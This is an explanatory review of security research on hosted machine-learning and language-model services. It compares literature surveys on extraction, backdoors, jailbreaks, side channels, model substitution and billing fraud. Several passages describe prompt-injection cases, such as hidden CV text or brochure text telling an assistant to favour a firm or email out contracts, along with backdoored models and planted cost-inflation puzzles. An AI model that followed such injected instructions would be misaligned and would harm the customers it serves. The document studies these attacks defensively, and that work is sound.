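# Research gaps in the security of third-party machine-learning services

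## What are third-party machine-learning services, and what can go wrong with them?

A hosted model service is a machine-learning model that one organisation trains, runs or resells and another organisation uses over a network. Older papers call this machine learning as a service, or MLaaS. Companies rent models because few organisations have the specialised chips, data and engineers needed to build and run them. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Models to Services* that users of large language models rarely run the models themselves.

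A company can outsource any of three jobs: training, fine-tuning, and answering requests. In training, the customer supplies data, and another firm does the computing and returns a finished model, which is essentially a long list of numbers (the parameters) learned from that data. Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model for a narrower task with a smaller set of examples. Some customers fine-tune a model they have downloaded, and others upload their examples and let the provider do it. Answering requests is the job that companies now outsource most visibly. The model stays on the provider's machines, and the customer sends an input and receives an output.

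The risks a company faces depend on which part of its machine learning it outsources. A provider that trains a model can tamper with it, and one that runs the model for the company can see every request. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early paper on tampered models, treated outsourced training and the fine-tuning of downloaded models as separate risks, and showed that a customer could receive a sabotaged model either way.

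### Who takes part

A construction company might use a document assistant to answer staff questions, such as "When does the warranty on the Harbour Street roof run out?", from its contracts, emails and supplier brochures. The company's software searches these files for passages that look relevant, then combines them with the question and some standing instructions, known as the system prompt, into one long text, the prompt. It sends the prompt to a reseller, which charges less than the model's provider does for direct access. The reseller forwards the prompt to the provider, passes the answer back, and bills the construction company monthly.

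The construction company is the customer, and the organisation that runs the model is the provider. The provider's machines handle requests from many customers at once, and a customer sharing them in this way is called a tenant. Suppliers produced the training data and model files that the provider used to build its model. The roofing firm that wrote one of the brochures also takes part, as an author of outside content, although it has no account with anybody and may not know that the assistant exists.

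Resellers are the least familiar of these parties. People use them for lower prices, for easier payment, or to reach models that are unavailable in their region. The connections from customer to reseller and from reseller to provider are both encrypted, but the reseller decrypts the request in between. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reseller can therefore rewrite the instructions, choose a different model, edit the answer and report any amount of usage.

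Some resellers are established companies that document where requests go. Others are what *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls shadow APIs (an API is the interface through which one program calls another). These sell access to well-known models using the reseller's own credentials, bypass the official provider's regional limits, and do not disclose how they reach the model. Zhang and colleagues found 17 such services used across 187 academic papers. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

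### What changed after the 2010s

The prediction services of the 2010s did a narrower job. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes services where a user uploaded a data set, the provider trained a model on it, and the model then answered queries over the web. A query was a row of values, say an applicant's age, income and loan amount. The answer was a label such as "will repay", usually with a confidence value. On some services the model's owner could charge other people for queries; Google set a minimum of $0.50 per thousand.

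Those services had security problems, which language models inherited. Language models also take instructions and data as one stream of text, so data in a prompt can tell the service to do something else, which a row of values could not. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. David C argues that a language model makes no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far, and that the weakness may therefore never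 be fully fixed.

Customers of language-model services also share computing resources in a new way. The software that runs the model processes several customers' requests together to save computation. It may also store its intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts with the same words. As a result, one customer's request can change how long another customer waits.

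Customers can also have trouble checking their bills. A price per query is easy to check, because the customer knows how many queries it sent. Language-model services instead charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, and count both input and output text. Some models also write out reasoning that the customer pays for but never sees, so the customer has to rely on a token count from the provider, which is paid by the token. According to Zhou and colleagues, these hidden tokens often outnumber the tokens of the answer by more than ten to one.

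### The kinds of attack

*Model extraction* means copying a hosted model's parameters or abilities by querying it. With simple models this is school algebra. A logistic regression, one of the standard models of the 2010s services, multiplies each of its *d* inputs by a weight, adds a constant, and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

An attacker who sees the probability can undo the last step and get a linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns, the weights w and the constant β. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that *d* + 1 random queries are then very likely enough to solve for the whole model. Against a language model, the attacker can instead collect answers and train another model on them. This technique, called distillation, also has many legitimate uses.

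*Membership inference* means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. If the training data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals that person's diagnosis. The attack works because models tend to fit the records they were trained on more closely than other records.

*Evasion* means altering an input so that the model misjudges it, as when a spammer rewords a message to get past a filter. The closest equivalent for language models is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to produce something its provider has told it to refuse.

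A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Evasion, by contrast, exploits a weakness already present in someone else's model. Gu and colleagues built a traffic-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they carried a particular sticker. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point, so a buyer running the usual checks would have accepted it.

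In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits the single text channel by supplying text that the model follows as an instruction, against the wishes of whoever built the application. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user who types the text. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is someone else, who leaves the text in a document or web page that the application will later read, as the job candidate did.

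A *side channel* is a leak of information through timing, message size or other by-products of running the service. Reusing prompt openings creates one, because an unusually fast response probably means the prompt began the same way as one the machine processed recently.

*Model substitution* means serving customers a different model than the one they paid for, usually a cheaper one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) distinguishes full substitution, where every request goes to the substitute, from mixed routing, where only some do. Mixed routing is harder to catch because many of the answers a customer checks will come from the model they paid for.

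*Cost inflation* means making the customer pay for more tokens than the service used or the job needed. A reseller can overstate the token count. An outsider can plant a puzzle in a web page so that a reasoning model works through it at the customer's expense, then gives the same answer it would have given without the puzzle.

Most of these attacks are standard entries in the field's reference works, but substitution and false billing are not. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, indexes several dozen attack entries but has none for either. This is partly because the taxonomy covers attacks on the statistical workings of models, not ordinary computer security. A reseller doesn't need to exploit those workings to swap models, but the customer still loses money.

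### How researchers frame and test an attack

A *threat model* is a statement of who attacks, what they want, what they can see and know, and what resources they have. For example, a museum that bars its skylights has planned for a burglar who comes over the roof, but not for a curator with a key. The two early papers define their threat models with some care. Tramèr and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees only what the query interface returns and wants to use as few queries as possible. Gu and colleagues assumed a far more powerful attacker, a dishonest trainer who can change the training in any way as long as the finished model has the structure the customer asked for and passes an accuracy test on data the trainer has never seen.

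How much the attacker knows matters most when somebody tests a defence. A *static attack* is one that was fixed before the defence was designed and is reused unchanged to test it. An *adaptive attack* is designed or tuned with knowledge of the defence. Researchers usually report the result of either test as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. A low success rate for a static attack is little evidence that the defence would stop an adaptive one. Vassilev and colleagues advise anyone who proposes a defence to try to break it too, and add that this work is slow and often not thorough.

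A *benchmark* is a shared set of test cases and scoring rules that lets different teams compare results. In a standard car crash test, for example, every car hits the same barrier at the same speed. If each manufacturer chose its own barrier, the scores would be hard to compare.

### The document assistant, attacked from four sides

The provider can read the construction company's prompts, including the contracts in them, without an attack. Four other parties could harm the assistant, each at a different point.

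A roofing firm can plant instructions in a company's AI assistant by adding white text on a white background to its brochure, saying that any question about warranties should be answered in the firm's favour. When the company's search software finds the brochure and pastes its text into the prompt, the model may follow the hidden instruction. If the assistant can also send email, the text can also instruct it to send the firm the company's contracts. The firm needs no account or technical access, as long as the brochure ends up in a folder the software searches. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists document chat over internal files among the uses exposed to this kind of poisoning.

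The reseller is further along the path and has far more control. It can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one. *KBF* (2026), a paper on detecting such swaps, describes this motive, and in its field test, 7 of 28 endpoints gave answers inconsistent with the model they claimed to serve. The reseller can also inflate the bill. Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to 20 resellers and to the official services. For one question, the official service counted 36 input tokens, while two resellers each reported 4,416. Five of the 20 reported surpluses of between 4,200 and 60,000 tokens. Either hidden instructions added by the reseller or false counting would produce such figures, and the test could not tell them apart. The researchers could confirm that the surplus was billed at only one of the five. They had not picked the resellers at random,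 so the results show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Another customer with an ordinary account can attack from inside the provider's machines. The attacker guesses how the assistant's prompts begin, sends each guess and times the reply. A fast reply suggests the guess is correct, and the attacker moves on to the next few words. This works only where the provider shares stored prompt openings between customers. Keeping a separate store for each account would stop it, except that customers who reach the provider through the same reseller's account would still share a store.

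The supplier of the model files may have compromised the model months before the construction company used the assistant. Suppose the provider built its service on a model from elsewhere, and that model has a backdoor that makes it leave the penalty clause out of a summary when a certain phrase appears in the contract. The construction company tests the assistant on a hundred old contracts and finds nothing wrong, because none of them contains the phrase.

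Zhou and colleagues describe a similar application under attack at several points at once, and they note that researchers have tended to study the attackers one at a time. Work on jailbreaks assumes a malicious user and an honest provider, work on prompt injection assumes an honest user and a malicious third party, and work on model extraction treats the provider as the victim. Each assumption is reasonable for its research question, but the construction company faces all of these parties together, and a defence against one may not stop another. For example, the company can filter hidden text out of the roofer's brochure before sending the prompt, but the reseller, who handles the prompt next, can still add its own instructions.

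## Which attacks and defences has research studied, and which has it neglected?

If researchers mostly study one attacker at a time, some attackers may get far more attention than others. Two reviews have tried to measure this by counting papers. One, from 2020, covers the prediction services of the 2010s, and the other, from November 2026, covers language-model services.

### The 2020 review

Qayyum, Ijaz and colleagues (2020), in *Securing Machine Learning in the Cloud*, searched publishers, conferences and preprint archives for papers on attacking or defending models that a third party hosts. By their last search, in June 2020, they had found 4,384 records. They removed duplicates and screened titles and abstracts, which left 384. They then excluded 230 that failed the entry criteria and 123 that did not deal with third-party hosting. Of the remaining 31 papers, 19 were on attacks, 6 on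 defences and 6 on both.

Four of the 19 attack papers dealt with model extraction, more than with any other attack. Others covered backdoors planted in face and traffic-sign recognisers, or photographs altered until a commercial service misidentified the brand or celebrity in them.

Qayyum and colleagues had three complaints about this work. The attacks were narrow, each tried in one particular setting. Most defences answered a single attack, and their designers had not considered an attacker who adapts. There were also too few defences: 12 papers offered one, while 25 presented an attack. (The review compares the 12 with 19, which leaves out the attacks in the six papers that did both.)

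The shortage of defences that the review found depends partly on which papers it included. It excluded one defence because the cloud was simulated on a single computer, but included an attack demonstrated in a Linux sandbox. In a sample of 31, a few such decisions can affect the result. The review's criticism about adaptive attackers is harder to check because it says "most" without giving a number.

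The team also says it lacked the time to assess the quality of the studies or validate their content, though it did run a standard checklist on the preprints, which made up about a quarter of the sample. A paper with one small experiment therefore counts as much as a thorough one.

### Defences that had little or no testing

The review by Qayyum and colleagues singled out two proposed defences as poorly tested. The original papers mostly support this assessment, but they also show a mistake in the review.

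One proposed defence against model copying is an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that an attacker would get only a rough copy of an ensemble, but said they had not tested this.

The review mistakenly lists differential privacy, a way of adding randomness to training so that no single record has much effect on the result, among the defences that Tramèr and colleagues evaluated. They only discussed it, and they gave a reason to doubt that using it in training would protect a model's weights. A training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero is perfectly private, since no record has any effect, but an attacker can still recover the weights.

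Researchers have tested rounding the confidence values that a service returns. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the equation-solving attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that saw only the labels. *ES Attack* (2020) later reported a similar result for neural networks. Rounding to two places did not stop any of the copying attacks tested, and rounding to one place weakened the paper's own attack without defeating it.

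The other poorly tested proposal concerned Google's video-labelling service. In *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) made a one-minute video that showed only a building. When they replaced the first frame of every second with a picture of a car, all the labels were about cars. When they replaced any other frame instead, the labels were still about buildings, so the service evidently analysed only the first frame of each second.

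They proposed that the service pick its frames at random. At 25 frames a second, an attacker who replaces one frame each second would then have a 4% chance of replacing the one the service picks. The researchers could not change Google's software, so they tested the idea by replacing frames at random while the service kept picking the first frame of each second, which gives the same odds. Even with two replacements a second, none of the labels matched the inserted picture.

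The paper reports a test of random frame picking only against an attacker who does not adapt to it. An attacker who knew about the defence could replace more frames, but the paper does not test this. It also suggests random picking to protect the service's detection of scene changes, but reports no test of that use.

The review ends with three open problems: models that hold up under attack, models that protect privacy, and better measures of security. For privacy, Qayyum and colleagues point out that a protocol using homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, had turned out to be vulnerable to model extraction. This example can mislead, because the encryption is there to hide the customer's data from the provider. It doesn't hide the model from the customer, who still receives correct answers and can learn from them.

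### The 2026 review

Zhou and colleagues searched for work up to June 2026 and found 2,316 records, or 1,487 without duplicates. They read 268 papers in full and kept 91. They found 29 more by following citations and running extra searches on thinly covered topics. Of the 120 studies, 52 are on attacks, 50 are on defences, and 18 are measurements or benchmarks. Each study had to concern a language model offered as a service, or some part of such a service, and had to include an experiment or a formal proof.

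The team sorted the studies by attacker and by the security goal at stake. They published the full coding, so the two tables below can give separate counts for attack and defence studies. A few studies appear in more than one row.

| Attacker | What the attacker can do | Attacks and measurements (of 70) | Defences (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-only user | Send prompts and read the answers | 45 | 20 |
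| Customisation user | Upload fine-tuning data | 2 | 1 |
| Content injector | Write documents, web pages or emails that enter the prompt | 9 | 10 |
| Side-channel observer | Time responses on shared machines, or watch encrypted traffic | 4 | 1 |
| Provider or intermediary | See all prompts and answers, and choose what to run | 6 | 20 |
| Supply-chain attacker | Tamper with training data or model files | 5 | 0 |

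| Goal | What it requires | Attacks and measurements (of 70) | Defences (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and application confidentiality | The model and the system prompt stay secret | 14 | 11 |
| User and data confidentiality | Prompts, answers and training data stay private | 24 | 22 |
| Behavioural integrity | The model follows its provider's rules and the right person's instructions | 33 | 20 |
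| Service integrity | The customer gets the model and the bill agreed on | 3 | 4 |
| Availability and cost | The service stays responsive and affordable under attack | 5 | 0 |
| Accountability and provenance | People can trace outputs and audit behaviour | 1 | 4 |

Service integrity is the least familiar of these goals, and Zhou and colleagues define it precisely. For every request *x*, two conditions must hold:

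D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε  and  c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

S(x) is the set of answers the service might give, with their probabilities, and M\*(x) is the same for the model in the contract. D measures how far apart they are, and ε allows for harmless differences between machines. The amount charged is c, the number of tokens the service actually used is τ(x), and the published price formula is π. A provider that swaps in a cheaper model breaks the first condition, and one that overstates the token count breaks the second. The definition also requires that the model files run no hidden code.

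The first condition also covers a less obvious kind of cheating. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) describes a provider that runs the advertised model and counts tokens correctly, but secretly intervenes to make the model write more. The bill is accurate, but the customer does not get the answers the contracted model would have given.

### Where the work has gone

Behavioural integrity, which covers jailbreaks and prompt injection, appears in 53 of the 120 studies (44.2%). User and data confidentiality follows at 38.3%, and model and application confidentiality at 20.8%. Query-only users appear as attackers in 54.2% of the studies. The most common pairing of attacker and goal, found in 30 studies, is a query-only user trying to make the model misbehave.

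The real share of work on behaviour is probably higher. Zhou and colleagues tried to include every study they could find on the other goals, but included only representative studies of behaviour because there were so many.

A larger count shows a similar overall pattern. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers. Jailbreaks appeared in 712 of them, prompt injection in 192, and attacks that disrupt the service or run up its costs in 49. Human reviewers checked 200 of the model's classifications and found that 92% were correct.

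The 932 papers came from a database of attacks and vulnerabilities with no published entry criteria, so it may over-represent jailbreaks. If it does, the other topics make up a larger share of the real literature than of the database. Iyer and colleagues wrongly argue that such a bias would strengthen their case because the neglected topics would be even more neglected than the count suggests. Still, the gap between 712 and 49 is too wide to be explained by a modest bias.

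An earlier survey of machine-learning software in general also found little work beyond the model and its data. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) collected 52 papers on threats, of which 30 covered attacks on the model, 15 attacks on data, and 7 attacks on the surrounding system.

### Billing, model swaps and running costs

Only 16 of the 120 studies (13.3%) deal with service integrity, cost or accountability, the goals closest to what a customer pays for. Seven concern service integrity, five cost and five accountability, with one study addressing two of these goals.

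The sample misses relevant work. Zhou and colleagues favoured established conferences and added preprints mainly when they were highly cited and came from well-known groups, which works against new topics. The sample omits *Token Inflation* (2026), which shows how a dishonest provider can fool billing audits, and at least three of the earlier studies it cites on substitution or billing. It also omits two proposals for auditing providers, *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) and *IMMACULATE* (2026).

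None of the 50 defences in the sample deals with cost attacks, although at least one such defence existed by then. *PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tracks how long each request runs, how much of the machine it uses, and how much text goes in and out. Users whose requests look abnormal lose reputation points. They then wait longer for their turn, and the system pushes the model to end their answers sooner. In tests on six open models under attack, the system let the service handle up to 500% more requests from ordinary users.

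That is a real defence, but the evidence for it is limited because the team tested it against only three already published attacks, on models they ran themselves. It also has to run on the provider's machines, so it does not help customers whose provider has not installed it.

Even if all seven missing studies met the entry criteria, the combined share for service integrity, cost and accountability would rise only from 13.3% to 18.1%. Adding the many behaviour studies that the team deliberately excluded would lower it again. Research has therefore neglected these three areas, but the claim that there is "no defence against cost attacks" is true only of the sample.

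### The provider as the attacker

Researchers often design defences against the provider but seldom study what a dishonest provider would do. The provider or an intermediary is the attacker in 20 of the 50 defences, but in only 6 of the 70 attack and measurement studies. Three of those six are about reconstructing text from embeddings, the lists of numbers that some services store in place of the text. Only two of the six are about providers that misreport what they serve.

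The defences are similarly skewed. Sixteen of the 20 protect secrets from a provider that might look at them, and the other four check whether the provider is honest about the model or the bill.

Customers can use few of these defences on their own. Ten rely on cryptography or special hardware, which give the strongest guarantees, but all ten need the provider's cooperation. Eight of the ten are protocols for running a model on data the provider cannot read, but researchers have demonstrated only two of the eight on models with at least 7 billion parameters.

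Customers can deploy six of the 20 defences without the provider's help. Five disguise or hold back sensitive parts of a prompt before the customer sends it, and the sixth is a statistical test of whether a service's answers match those of a reference model. This finding is less sensitive to sampling than the other findings because it follows from how the techniques work. For example, a customer cannot make a provider's computers run a cryptographic protocol.

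### Tests on real services

Researchers included a production service in 45 of the 70 attack and measurement studies (64.3%) but in only 15 of the 50 defence studies (30%). Zhou and colleagues present this as a gap in realism, because nobody knows whether a defence tested only on the researchers' own models would work on a commercial service.

The published coding suggests that lack of access is the main reason researchers have tried a smaller share of defences than attacks on production services. Thirty of the 50 defences have to be built into the provider's model or software, where outside researchers cannot install anything, and they tried only 3 of these on a production service. They tried 12 of the 20 defences that a customer can deploy, or 60%, which is close to the figure for attacks. Providers are in the best position to close the gap.

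### Tests against attackers who adapt

Of the 20 defences meant to constrain a model's behaviour, 5 had a full test against an adaptive attack, 7 had a partial one and 8 had none. Adaptive tests matter because many defences that looked strong against static attacks failed when other researchers attacked them adaptively.

Whether a test counts as "full" is a matter of judgement, and here the coders agreed least. One author coded all 120 studies, and a second independently coded a random 30. The team measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

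κ = (p − q) / (1 − q)

Here *p* is how often the coders agreed and *q* is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.94 for whether a study was an attack, a measurement or a defence, but 0.71 for adaptive testing. If chance alone would give 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.71 means the coders agreed about 86% of the time.

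Even that figure rests on few cases, because the question of adaptive testing applied to only 28 of the 50 defences, and a random quarter of the studies would include about seven of them. Reclassifying two defences in either direction would change the share with a full test from 25% to 15% or 35%. But the coders would have to be wrong about six of the 20 before a majority had a full test, so the broad finding is fairly safe. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that most evaluations of agents (models that can take actions such as sending email) use a fixed attack.

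### Shared machines, suppliers and combined defences

All four attack and measurement studies on side channels date from 2024 or 2025, and three of them found leaks on production services. The sample includes one defence against such leaks, SafeKV, which lets customers share stored prompt openings only when a detector classifies the text as harmless.

This gap is closing faster than the count shows. *CacheSolidarity* (2026), another defence against timing leaks between customers, appeared in March 2026 but is not in the sample. It describes three earlier approaches: giving each customer a separate store, adding random delays, and separating only the prompts a language model classifies as sensitive. Two more defences, *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) and *Mirage* (2026), came out after the search ended.

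The sample undercounts recent work. It has 55 studies from 2024 but only 28 from 2025, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to slow indexing and the time new papers take to collect citations. Topics that became active in 2025 and 2026, such as side channels and billing, are undercounted the most.

The sample also has only three studies of attackers who upload fine-tuning data and five of attackers in the supply chain. It contains no defence against the supply-chain attackers. The entry criteria may partly explain the lack of defences, because research on inspecting a downloaded model file can fall outside a review of hosted services.

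Hardly anyone has studied how defences work together. Zhou and colleagues divide a service into five layers: the supply of the model, the software that runs it, the interface, the assembly of the prompt, and the use of the output. Only seven studies in the sample (5.8%) cover more than one layer, and none tests a combination of defences from different layers. For example, a provider might run the model inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that shields a computation from the owner of the machine. No study checks whether the timing leak remains if the software inside still shares stored prompt openings between customers.

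### The 2020 complaints today

Researchers have now described many attacks, but much of the variety lies within one kind. Iyer and colleagues counted 2,521 attacks, of which 1,350 are jailbreaks. They reached this count after merging different names for the same attack, including 29 names for one well-known jailbreak method.

The complaint about adaptive attackers still holds, since only 5 of the 20 behaviour defences had a full adaptive test. We can't tell whether this is an improvement because the 2020 review gave no comparable figure.

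The complaint that there are too few defences is no longer true in general. Zhou and colleagues found 50, and these are only a sample. There are still too few defences against cost attacks, dishonest billing and tampering by suppliers.

Of the three open problems from 2020, privacy has received the most work. The 2026 sample includes 22 defences that protect user data, although customers cannot deploy most of them alone. Researchers still cannot build robust models, judging by how often adaptive attacks succeed. Ways of measuring security are also still poor. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* says that most evaluations of agent defences report how many attacks a defence stops but not how often it blocks legitimate work. It adds that stopping 95% of attacks is little use if the defence also flags 40% of normal behaviour.

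Comparing the two reviews does not establish a trend. Defences appear in 12 of the 31 papers in the 2020 review (39%) and make up 50 of the 120 studies in the 2026 review (42%), but the 2020 review allowed a paper to count as both an attack and a defence, while the 2026 review gave each study a single type. No paper appears in both samples, because the 2026 review covers only language models and treats the early work on prediction services as background. The shares of papers tested on real services are not comparable either, because the 2020 review included only papers involving third-party hosting.

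Even reviews of the same technology can end up with very different samples. For *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) started with 2,217 records on the security of language models, close to the 2,316 that Zhou and colleagues found. They kept 198 papers, compared with Zhou and colleagues' 120, after dropping 106 that they judged to lack substantial discussion. Such choices could easily account for a difference of a few percentage points between the reviews' findings.

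## Do the threats that researchers assume match the attacks that happen?

Counting papers shows where researchers have worked, which may not be where attackers are active. To compare the two, we need to know exactly what attack each study assumes and have a record of real attacks. But researchers are often imprecise about their assumptions, and nobody keeps a complete record of real attacks.

### What a threat model has to state

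Academic threat models usually describe what the attacker knows, can do and wants, as Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. That may be enough for a machine-learning model on a researcher's own computer, but a threat model for a hosted service should also state how the attacker gets in, what the attacker can spend, and which parts of the service it covers.

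The model is rarely an attacker's only obstacle. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers, each mixing machine learning with other techniques. A spammer has to get past all of them and does not see the result immediately, so an attack that fools a single model in a laboratory may fail against the full system.

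An attacker's budget is also hard to specify well. Researchers usually count queries, but this was misleading in a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors that Apruzzese and colleagues examined. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise, which a query count leaves out.

A threat model for the construction company's document assistant could look like this. The budgets are invented, but a real threat model would need such figures.

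| Attacker | Access | Knowledge | Budget | Goal | Parts of the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roofing firm | Writes a brochure; has no account | Suspects the assistant exists; can buy common filtering software | Two days of one employee's time | Favourable answers on warranties, or copies of contracts | Document search, prompt, email |
| Another customer | Sends its own requests and times the replies | Knows how system prompts often begin | $500 of queries | The assistant's instructions, or contract text | Shared machines |
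| Reseller | Reads and can change every prompt, answer and bill | Knows every model's price, but not what the company checks | Less than the profit from cheating | Lower running costs or higher bills | Link between company and provider |
| Provider | Controls the model and the machines | Sees everything the company sends | Less than the profit from cheating | The same, or use of the contracts | Model, machines, billing |
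| Model supplier | Changes training data or model files | Has never heard of the company | Months of work, spread over many victims | Summaries that omit penalty clauses | Model |
| Thief with the company's service key | Sends requests on the company's account | Knows the key | The price of a stolen key | Free use of the model | Account, billing |

This version trusts the company's own staff and assumes the reseller's software is secure. An intruder who broke into that software would have all the reseller's powers but not its interest in keeping customers. The thief is an ordinary criminal who needs no knowledge of machine learning. Zhou and colleagues list six kinds of attacker but have no separate class for this kind of criminal.

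A written threat model shows how much access a fair test should give the attacker. The roofing firm never sees the assistant's answers, so letting it try 10,000 questions would be too generous. But the firm could buy the same filter the company uses and rewrite its brochure until it passed, so the test should give the firm access to that filter.

### What practitioners report

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, ten of which relied on hosted services. Only five organisations had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the tools to secure their models. One security analyst worried mainly about targeted phishing and malware, and said attacks on models looked futuristic. Another respondent, whose company used a hosted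 service, expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

The interviewers also asked which attack on a list would do the most damage. Ten organisations chose poisoned training data and six chose model copying. Nobody chose the only attack by a malicious provider on the list, in which the provider recovers a customer's training data. The list did not include model substitution or false billing, so the survey cannot show whether anyone worried about them.

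The sample of 28 organisations was small and included no start-ups. Twenty-two of them worked in security-sensitive fields such as banking and health care, so the average company was probably less prepared than those sampled.

Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people working on AI between April and July 2023 and compared their answers with the assumptions in published attacks. They found that all six attacks they considered were possible in practice, but that researchers often assumed attackers had more access than they usually do. For example, white-box evasion requires access to the model itself, and only 4.1% of respondents let outsiders both access the model and submit inputs to it. The share that let outsiders submit inputs, with or without access to the model, was 34.6%.

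Their comparison of query limits is less convincing. Of 40 papers on model copying, 25 needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, while only about 12% of respondents set a limit in that range. Most of the others allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the limit is higher or absent, as it is for about 24% of respondents. Reducing the attack to a few dozen queries would raise that share to 44% at most. The 12% figure therefore understates how close the research is to practice, and reducing the number of queries is useful.

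The survey is also of limited use to companies that rent language models, because the team did not recruit people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. However, its finding that 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned someone else's model is relevant to them. Only 6.6% said outsiders could access their training data, so attackers may find it easier to get in through a supplier's model.

Many companies set priorities using ranked lists of risks from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. In a 2026 survey for its new list on language-model applications, about 29 practitioners scored the risks. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026), who help lead the project, compared the practitioners' ranking with 6,639 recorded incidents. The ranking agreed only weakly with the incidents, with a kappa of about 0.20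 and a margin of error that included zero.

The practitioners may still have been right. Of the 6,639 incidents, 6,297 came from databases of software vulnerabilities, where an entry can describe a flaw that nobody has exploited. Language models sorted the incidents into categories, and for one category only 13% of their labels were right. OWASP based a quarter of its final ranking on the incidents and three quarters on the practitioners' votes, which seems reasonable given the quality of the data.

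### What the incident records show

Adversarial examples are the altered inputs used in evasion attacks, and researchers often design them by careful calculation. Apruzzese and colleagues searched for them in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found none. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which could not confidently classify about 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades.

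Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers' simple tactics explain why security practitioners have not prioritised defences against sophisticated attacks. Their phishing data fits this view but does not establish it, because the sample contained only pages that left the detector unsure and so excluded any attack that made it confidently wrong. The team wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers ever use the calculations in research papers.

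Catalogues of "real-world" attacks can also mislead. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases taken mainly from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the American non-profit MITRE. One problem it describes is that academics carried out some of the attacks on production services, without malice. Such a case shows that an attack works, but not that a criminal would want to use it.

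The AI Incident Database has grown since Apruzzese and colleagues searched it, reaching 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026 according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) compares 320 incidents from the database with 260 academic papers and the vulnerability policies of 264 AI companies. Most of the incidents concerned harmful or false content, while researchers and companies concentrated on technical flaws. More than a third of the companies had no policy. Those that had one were most consistent in accepting reports of data access and model extraction, and they most often ruled out reports of jailbreaks and false output.

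The difference arises partly because the database contains only incidents that journalists, users and researchers notice and submit. Anyone can take a screenshot of an offensive answer, but the victim of a timing attack or model theft may never find out about it.

Jailbreaks are the clearest case where research matches real attacks, since they are the attack that researchers study most and criminals have used them for profit. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of underground markets that found 212 malicious services for sale. Some used jailbreak prompts on public language-model services, and the others were built on models with no safeguards.

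### Attacks that run up the bill

For cost attacks, by contrast, researchers have shown many ways to make a model produce far more tokens than it needs, but there is little evidence that anyone has done this to a real victim. Lambros and Wilson could not estimate how many such incidents their data missed, so the risk's place in the OWASP ranking depends entirely on the practitioners' votes.

The simplest method is a prompt that keeps the model writing. One such attack, Engorgio, suppresses the token that normally ends an answer, so the model continues until it reaches the length limit. Attackers who use their own pay-per-token account pay for the extra tokens themselves, so the attack costs somebody else money only if it goes through another company's application, such as a public chatbot whose developer pays the provider.

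An attacker can plant content without using the application. *OverThink* (2025) tested planted puzzles that come with a reason to solve them. In one example, a user asks when the first human landed on Mars, and the retrieved article contains a long decision problem, with instructions to solve it and slip the word "true" or "false" into the answer depending on the result. The model correctly replies that nobody has landed on Mars, but uses 10,624 reasoning tokens instead of 384. *CODE* (2026) plants contradictions for the same purpose in the documents that an application searches.

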